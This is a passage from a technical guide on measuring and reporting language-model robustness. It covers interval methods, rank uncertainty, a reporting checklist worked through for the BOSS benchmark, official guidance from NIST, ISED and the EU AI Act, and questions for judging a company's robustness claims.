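If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5. The 10,000 answers are then worth about 950 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.97 points. Even an unlimited number of versions would be worth no more than 1,000 independent answers, so new items are more useful than new versions.

For perturbations, it is easiest to calculate one drop per item by subtracting the average result over its variants from the original result, and then apply the paired method to the 500 drops. Ackerman and colleagues did something similar for Cohen's h by resampling each original item together with all its variants.

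Items can also be related because they share a passage, as in reading tests, or are translations of the same question, as in multilingual tests. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlations within each group. On DROP, where 9,622 questions share 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. It was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions in ten languages, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

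This correction needs many groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 maths problems from GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of each problem by changing details in a template. The standard deviation of the model's score across draws was 2.7 points with 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 10 templates and 10 variants of each. The ordinary interval's width barely changed, so its coverage fell to 51%. Resampling whole templates raised coverage to only 85%. In a test of 40 coding tasks from a single software project, the interval from resampling projects had zero coverage, since there was only one project to resample.

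Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier results and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the concentrated GSM-Symbolic tests, this raised coverage to 93–98%. The maths results come from one small model, but on the coding tasks, results from a few earlier systems were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one.

### The bootstrap over items and over tasks

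The bootstrap is useful for summaries whose uncertainty has no simple formula, such as F1 or a mean win rate. For a set of 500 items, a program draws 500 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the summary, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw should keep together all the models' answers to an item and to its altered versions. For NER, drawing whole sentences or documents is better than drawing single names.

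The bootstrap is a poor correction for worst-case scores. Resampling adds noise to scores that are already noisy, so the lowest resampled score tends to be even lower than the lowest observed score.

A claim about tasks in general requires resampling tasks as well as items. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) demonstrates the bootstrap for scores combined across tasks. It also uses Bayesian hierarchical models, which estimate the individual task scores together with the spread between tasks. Neither method can make up for having too few tasks.

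GPT-3.5-turbo's 1.1-point lead in BOSS is the average of differences of 15.8, 3.3 and −15.9 points on three tasks. Treating these tasks as a random sample and using the t-distribution, which allows for small samples, gives an interval from −38.5 to 40.7, so the data are compatible with a large advantage in either direction.

A bootstrap over the same three tasks gives a narrower interval, from −15.9 to 15.8, but it is wrong because there are only 27 possible draws and none can include a task more extreme than those already tested. Larger test sets wouldn't help, because item noise contributes only about a point. Sentiment analysis, NLI and NER weren't chosen at random, so even the wide interval understates the uncertainty about other tasks, and the results support a claim only about these three.

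### Intervals for ranks

A ranking doesn't show how close the scores are. In sentiment analysis, text-davinci-003 led gpt-3.5-turbo by 0.42, 0.55 and 0.19 points, but none of these leads is significant by Wang's rule, which requires about 1.3, 0.6 and 2.5 points respectively.

A rank interval is the range of positions a model could plausibly hold in a ranking. To find it, the tester compares the model with every other model using paired tests. The model's best plausible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. In a ranking of ten models, if two are significantly better than the model and five are significantly worse, its interval is third to fifth.

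Making many comparisons will produce false differences. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, of which two or three would differ "significantly" at the 5% level by chance. Likewise, if 20 harmless perturbations are tested independently at that level, there is a 64% chance that at least one appears to have an effect.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. It sorts the p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if there were no real difference, from smallest to largest. With three tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and the procedure stops at the first failure. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first is significant, because 0.03 is above 0.05/2 and the procedure stops there.

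Rank intervals also depend on what the tester treats as a random sample. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed 15 models on MMLU, using 57 subjects with 100 questions each and 100 versions of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 answers per model as independent, each model had a single clear rank. Treating the prompts as the sample gave similar results. But when they treated the subjects as the sample, the same scores gave overlapping intervals, and three models could plausibly be fourth. The ranking is therefore much less certain for new subjects than for the 57 tested.

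With so many answers, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore suggest setting an indifference margin in advance, such as 2 points, and testing whether one model beats another by more than that. A margin would help with robustness rankings too, since some of the rank changes in *Brittlebench* might also have appeared if the original prompt had been rerun.

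Predicting a model's rank on a new task is harder still. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) combine the rank intervals from individual tasks into a prediction. With N tasks, their method must allow an error rate of at least 2/(N + 1), plus the error rate of the task intervals themselves. With three tasks and a 95% interval for each, it can guarantee only 45% coverage. Reducing the 2/(N + 1) term to 5% takes 39 tasks, and all of them must come from the same population as the new task.

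In simulations where some models were equally good, bootstrap rank intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on Holm's correction. That is a good reason not to bootstrap ranks when several models have similar scores.

### Official guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026, with a section on analysing and reporting results, and invited comments until the end of March. A more technical NIST report by Keller and colleagues followed in February. It recommends that evaluators state which kind of accuracy they are estimating, which statistical model they use and what that model assumes, but it doesn't prescribe one formula. The International Network's guide doesn't cover how to interpret results.

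Keller and colleagues favour generalised linear mixed models, which other fields have long used. The simplest version resembles item response theory but also assumes that question difficulties follow a common distribution. NIST tried this on 22 models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, it gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages or averages over repeated answers. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, which evaluators can partly check against the data.

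These statistical models also separate variation between questions from variation within them. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables and one about formal logic. Their results on each logic question were less consistent, while the table questions differed more from one another. Repeating questions would therefore help more to steady the logic score, and adding new questions would help more with the table score. A robustness tester could add a term for each perturbation to estimate all the drops together while accounting for the questions they share.

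## What a robustness report should include

A reader can check a drop, an average or an interval only if the report contains the numbers behind it. Most published results include too little detail to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and sorted them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The temperature was missing in 93.9% and the limit on answer length in 95.6%.

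These percentages may be somewhat too high because they are based on entries in a database that draws on leaderboards, evaluation software and community contributions. A setting that a developer mentions only in the text of a report could count as missing.

### The standard, item by item

The items marked "essential" take little effort to report, because the tester already has the information or can calculate it from the results. The other items need extra model runs or human work.

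| Item | What to report | Error it prevents | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suite | Version, date, selection rule and rejected tests | Reading a collection of hard tests as a forecast | Essential |
| 2. Scores | Baseline and shifted score for every model, dataset and condition, with the metric and number of items | Calling a weak model robust because it has little to lose | Essential |
| 3. Drop | The exact formula, with one worked example | Confusing points with percentages | Essential |
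| 4. Chance and ceiling | The scores from guessing and from always giving the most common answer; a human or strong model's score | Counting lucky guesses as skill, or blaming the model for bad labels | Chance essential; ceiling if the budget allows |
| 5. Settings | Model version, provider, date, full prompts, temperature, seeds, reasoning effort and answer limit | Blaming the new data for a change in settings | Essential |
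| 6. Unusable answers | The scoring rule for refusals, unparseable answers and cut-off answers, with counts for each condition | Mistaking a formatting failure for a lack of skill | Essential |
| 7. Altered items | The share of a random sample that kept the right answer, and who judged it | Penalising a model that read the item correctly | Small sample essential; several judges if the budget allows |
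| 8. Overall score | Aggregation rule, weights and missing cells | Letting an unstated choice decide the ranking | Essential if there is an overall score |
| 9. Uncertainty | Intervals for drops and for differences between models, with the sources of variation they include | Treating luck as a difference | Item intervals essential; repeated runs and training seeds if the budget allows |
| 10. Ranking check | The ranking under a second rule and with each task left out | Presenting an order that depends on the method | Essential if the report ranks models |

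A robustness report is more useful if it includes a file that records whether each model got each item right under each condition. Readers need this file to calculate paired intervals or the share of items a model gets right under every perturbation.

If evaluators publish the test items, later models may train on them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends keeping part of each dataset private. Evaluators can still publish the scores for private items under ID numbers, so readers can calculate the statistics without seeing the questions.

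### Versions and settings

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends version numbers such as v1.0.0, in which the first number changes when the evaluation's design changes, the second when something is added and the third when bugs are fixed. A robustness suite needs a stricter rule, because adding a perturbation would change only the second number, yet worst-case results from v1.0.0 and v1.1.0 would not be comparable.

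Results are also easy to mix up without a label for each run. In the BOSS preprint by Yuan and colleagues, the fine-tuned toxicity model scores 57.47 on AdvCivil in one table and 50.67 in another, although a caption says the two tables show the same results.

The two scores used to calculate a drop should come from the same model version, provider and settings. A provider can change how it runs a model without changing the model's name. If a tester measures the baseline in March and the shifted score in June, such a change could look like a lack of robustness. Taking the baseline from the developer's report carries the same risk, because the developer may have used a better prompt or more reasoning. The International Network points out that even at temperature zero, answers can vary with how a provider batches requests.

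The report should also state which data the tester used to improve the prompt. Suppose a model scores 80 on ordinary items and 70 on altered ones. If the tester then adjusts the prompt using only ordinary items, the scores might become 84 and 70. The drop grows from 10 points to 14, even though the model's score on the altered items hasn't changed.

### Refusals and unparseable answers

Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 ordinary items. On the altered versions it gets 700 right and 200 wrong, and the scoring program can't read the other 100 answers. If unreadable answers count as wrong, the score is 70% and the drop is 10 points. If the tester leaves them out, the score is 77.8% and the drop is 2.2 points.

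A robustness report should count unusable answers as wrong by default, because they don't give the user a right answer. But it should also give the number of unusable answers for each condition, since a developer can often fix a formatting problem without changing the model.

In BOSS, for example, Yuan and colleagues prompted T0-3B and T5-3B without training them for the task, and both scored 0 on all four NER sets. The prompt for these models was only the text between the words "ner text:" and "label:", with no list of name types or description of the answer format. The prompt for gpt-3.5-turbo included both. The zeros may therefore reflect only the missing instructions. After training on the full dataset, T5-3B scored 46.80 on Few-NERD.

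The preprint doesn't state a rule for unusable answers, and some of its scores suggest that the number of scored items varied. Gpt-3.5-turbo's score of 48.95% on WANLI's 5,000 test items would require 2,447.5 right answers. Its score of 50.82% on ContractNLI's 2,091 items is also impossible if every item was scored.

Yuan and colleagues may have left out items without a usable answer, or averaged several runs. Leaving out one WANLI item and seven ContractNLI items would be enough to produce the printed scores, so the effect may be tiny, but a reader can't tell.

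NER needs additional scoring rules, including one for names that occur twice, because the answer format for gpt-3.5-turbo lists the words in each name but not their positions.

### A filled-in report for the running example

The intervals below are new calculations from the scores and the numbers of test items. The shifted sets are in the same order as in the BOSS table.

| Task | Entry | Baseline | Shifted scores | Mean shifted score | Absolute drop (95% interval) |
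|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Fine-tuned | 90.94 | 47.38, 49.90, 75.16 | 57.48 | 33.5 (32.4 to 34.5) |
| | gpt-3.5-turbo | 85.63 | 74.46, 68.33, 77.04 | 73.28 | 12.4 (11.3 to 13.4) |
| NLI | Fine-tuned | 89.40 | 36.19, 37.06, 63.32 | 45.52 | 43.9 (42.7 to 45.0) |
| | gpt-3.5-turbo | 68.78 | 46.84, 50.82, 48.95 | 48.87 | 19.9 (18.5 to 21.3) |
| NER | Fine-tuned | 79.89 | 69.10, 48.01, 45.45 | 54.19 | 25.7 (needs item-level answers) |
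| | gpt-3.5-turbo | 36.53 | 51.36, 30.29, 33.35 | 38.33 | −1.8 (needs item-level answers) |

| Item | Entry | Not stated in the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Suite | BOSS, preprint of 7 June 2023; three of its five tasks; shifted sets chosen partly because the fine-tuned model did badly on them | gpt-3.5-turbo's scores on the rejected sets |
| Scores | Accuracy for sentiment and NLI, micro F1 for NER | Exact number of items scored for gpt-3.5-turbo |
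| Drop | Baseline score minus the mean of the three shifted scores, in points | – |
| Chance and ceiling | 33.3 for guessing in sentiment and NLI, near 0 in NER; always giving the same answer probably scores 46.29 on ContractNLI | Label shares in NLI; human scores |
| Settings | Full prompts; gpt-3.5-turbo used zero-shot | Size of the fine-tuned models ("base" or "large"); version and test date of gpt-3.5-turbo; temperature; number of runs |
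| Unusable answers | – | Scoring rule and counts |
| Altered items | Not applicable, because these tasks have no altered copies of baseline items | – |
| Overall score | Mean of the three task means, equally weighted: 52.4 for the fine-tuned models, 53.5 for gpt-3.5-turbo; no missing cells | – |
| Uncertainty | Intervals cover the choice of items only | Intervals; item-level answers; variation between training seeds |
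| Ranking check | gpt-3.5-turbo comes first under five of nine rules; the fine-tuned models lead if sentiment is left out, and tie if NLI is | – |

The NLI intervals are too narrow. ContractNLI pairs each contract with the same 17 hypotheses, so its 2,091 items come from only 123 contracts, and a model that misreads one contract may get several items wrong.

The completed form supports the modest conclusion that which entry is better depends on the task, and that the overall ranking depends on how one combines the tasks. The preprint doesn't include enough information to repeat the gpt-3.5-turbo tests exactly.

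### How a developer reports robustness

*Brittlebench* (2026) is a useful example because most of its researchers work at Meta and it compares Meta's Llama models with competitors' models. As a research paper, it has more room to describe its method than a typical model announcement.

Romanou and colleagues meet several of the essential requirements. They name the exact version of GPT-5, state its reasoning setting and Claude's temperature, and publish their code. They also acknowledge that each result comes from a single run. They checked 100 altered items for each combination of benchmark and perturbation, which is more than the minimum.

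The formulas are less reliable. The main table gives a "range" for each group of perturbations, which the caption defines as the difference between the best and worst perturbation. GPT-5 lost between 4 and 6 points with every paraphrase, so its range should be less than 2 points, but the table lists 5.66. That fits only if the range also includes the score on the original prompt. A worked example would have exposed the mismatch between the caption and the table.

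The main table also reports drops without baseline scores or the score expected from guessing. Readers therefore can't see from it that putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 43.48 to 21.87. Random guessing would earn about 25% on most of these benchmarks, so the model may often have failed to give a readable answer letter. A count of unusable answers would show whether it did. If that is the cause, the "21%" drop in the paper's abstract mostly reflects answer format.

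The wording of claims should also match the reported figures. The text describes GPT-5 as having the largest absolute declines, but its average drop is 5.13 points, compared with 11.45 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Developers' announcements usually contain much less. Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs with published results from both the developer and an outside tester. The outside testers' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none.

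### Documentation schemes

Older templates left testers free to decide what to include. In 2020, Goel and colleagues found little consistency in the documentation on Hugging Face, even between models trained for the same task. Recent schemes are more specific, but none of those below covers the whole list.

*Evaluation Cards* combines information about benchmarks, test runs and models in one record. Its design draws on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The record places each score in a hierarchy of five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a metric. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is actually accuracy on one part of a smaller set called MATH-500.

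The cards flag missing settings, incomplete documentation, results that only one party has reported, and scores that differ between reports. In 94 of the 181 groups with results from more than one organisation, scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold is the same for small and large test sets.

To cover robustness, the hierarchy would need a level for the test condition. A tester could enter the typo version of a benchmark as one of its parts, but nothing would link that score to the baseline or show how to calculate the drop. The minimum settings also leave out the seed. The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the cards, advises developers to use standard splits, state their units and avoid changing the metric without saying so. Following this advice would prevent some of the confusion over percentages and points.

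ISED asks evaluators to disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. Every robustness report should disclose conflicts of interest, because a developer can choose perturbations that its own model handles well.

ISED also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, with an interval from 74% to 89%. ISED notes that a second model with 87 right may not be better, because the two intervals overlap. However, overlap alone doesn't prove that there is no difference, so an interval for the difference itself is better.

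### Official guidance on benchmarks

NIST's draft guide AI 800-2, released in January 2026, is voluntary and mainly concerns capability tests, but it says that many of its practices also apply to robustness. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers uncertainty and tells evaluators to qualify their claims. It also suggests reporting results for individual items as well as totals, and treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

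NIST also warns that an ordinary statistical analysis may not account for changes in prompt format. The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to also ask for results under altered inputs, variation between runs, and worst-case outcomes, and to warn that a single run doesn't establish reliability. In their own study, they ran each task five times.

Their proposal partly promotes the framework from their own paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, but the argument for repeated runs doesn't depend on that framework. A model that always fails the same 30% of tasks needs a different remedy from one that fails a different 30% each time, and you can't tell them apart from a single run.

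The International Network gives more practical detail. It tells evaluators to keep full logs, record the model version, provider, prompt templates, scoring rules and exact code version, and document how they combine several attempts at an item. It suggests reporting averages for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk assessment. Its guidance doesn't cover interpretation, so it can't settle whether a model with a smaller drop is more robust. It advises evaluators to look for unintended refusals in the logs but gives no rule for scoring them.

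Other NIST projects leave similar gaps. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) asked for comments on how its dataset and model templates should include test results and which parts should be compulsory. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes how organisations can design assessments to suit their own goals, which makes results more relevant to each organisation but harder to compare. NIST lists wider robustness tests and better handling of uncertainty as remaining work on CoRIx, the scoring method in its ARIA pilot.

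### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some reporting of robustness, but only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

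Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

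Neither article sets a maximum drop, names a robustness metric or lists the shifts to test. Article 15 leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The Act also uses "robustness" more broadly than most language-model papers do. It includes resilience to faults in the system or its surroundings, which a provider can improve with backups. Measuring drops in accuracy would not capture that improvement. The Act treats inputs designed to fool a model as a matter of cybersecurity rather than robustness. A provider that reports only typo tests would cover a small part of what the two articles require.

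The standard above could help a provider write useful instructions. Suppose a high-risk product used the fine-tuned tagger from BOSS. "F1 of 79.9" would give an accuracy level and a metric, but a law firm would learn much more from "F1 of 79.9 on Wikipedia and 48.0 on legal text", because legal text is a foreseeable circumstance in which the system does worse.

According to the International Network, the EU's Code of Practice requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to show that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Reporting the settings and the selection rule would help them do so, but these requirements don't set a format for robustness results.

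### How to judge a published claim

Suppose a company announces that model X is 30% more robust than model Y. In its test, both models score 80 on product reviews. On tweets, X scores 66 and Y scores 60. The same result allows four descriptions:

| What the company compares | Result for X |
|---|---|
| Shifted scores, in points | 6 points higher |
| Shifted scores, as a ratio | 10% higher |
| Errors on the shifted data | 15% fewer |
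| Absolute drops (14 and 20 points) | 30% smaller |

All four are correct, but the last sounds the most impressive. A reader can work through the claim with these questions:

1. **Robust to what?** Find the names of the tests and compare them with the intended use. If the company names no test, the claim can't be checked and there is no reason to go on.
2. **What is the 30% a percentage of?** Look for the formula and recalculate the figure from the scores. If the report gives only the percentage, ask for the scores.
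3. **Did the models start from the same baseline?** A third model that fell from 50 to 36 would also have a drop 30% smaller than Y's, but it would score 24 points lower than Y on tweets. Its relative drop would be larger than Y's (28% compared with 25%).
4. **What would guessing score?** With three equally common labels, X and Y are 33 and 27 points above guessing on tweets. If always answering "neutral" scored 60, Y would have shown no skill there at all.
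5. **Did both models get a fair test?** Compare the prompts, reasoning settings and treatment of unusable answers. Check whether either model may have trained on the test data, and whether anyone used one model's failures to choose the items.
6. **Are the right answers right?** For altered items, look for a human check. For data from another source, check that the labels mean the same thing in both sets.
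7. **Could the difference be chance?** With 200 reviews and 200 tweets, Wang's rule of thumb gives an interval of about −3 to 15 points for the 6-point difference between the drops. The test would then be too small to support the claim.
8. **Does one test or one rule decide the result?** If the claim covers a whole suite, leave out each task in turn and try a second way of combining them.
9. **Who ran the test, and has anyone repeated it?** An outside result matters most when the company chose the tests itself.

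Asking the questions in this order saves effort, because the early ones can be answered from the report alone and the later ones may require data or new tests. If the company's claim passes the first six but fails the seventh, an accurate version would be: "Both models scored 80 on 200 reviews. On 200 tweets, X scored 66 and Y scored 60, a difference that could be due to chance."
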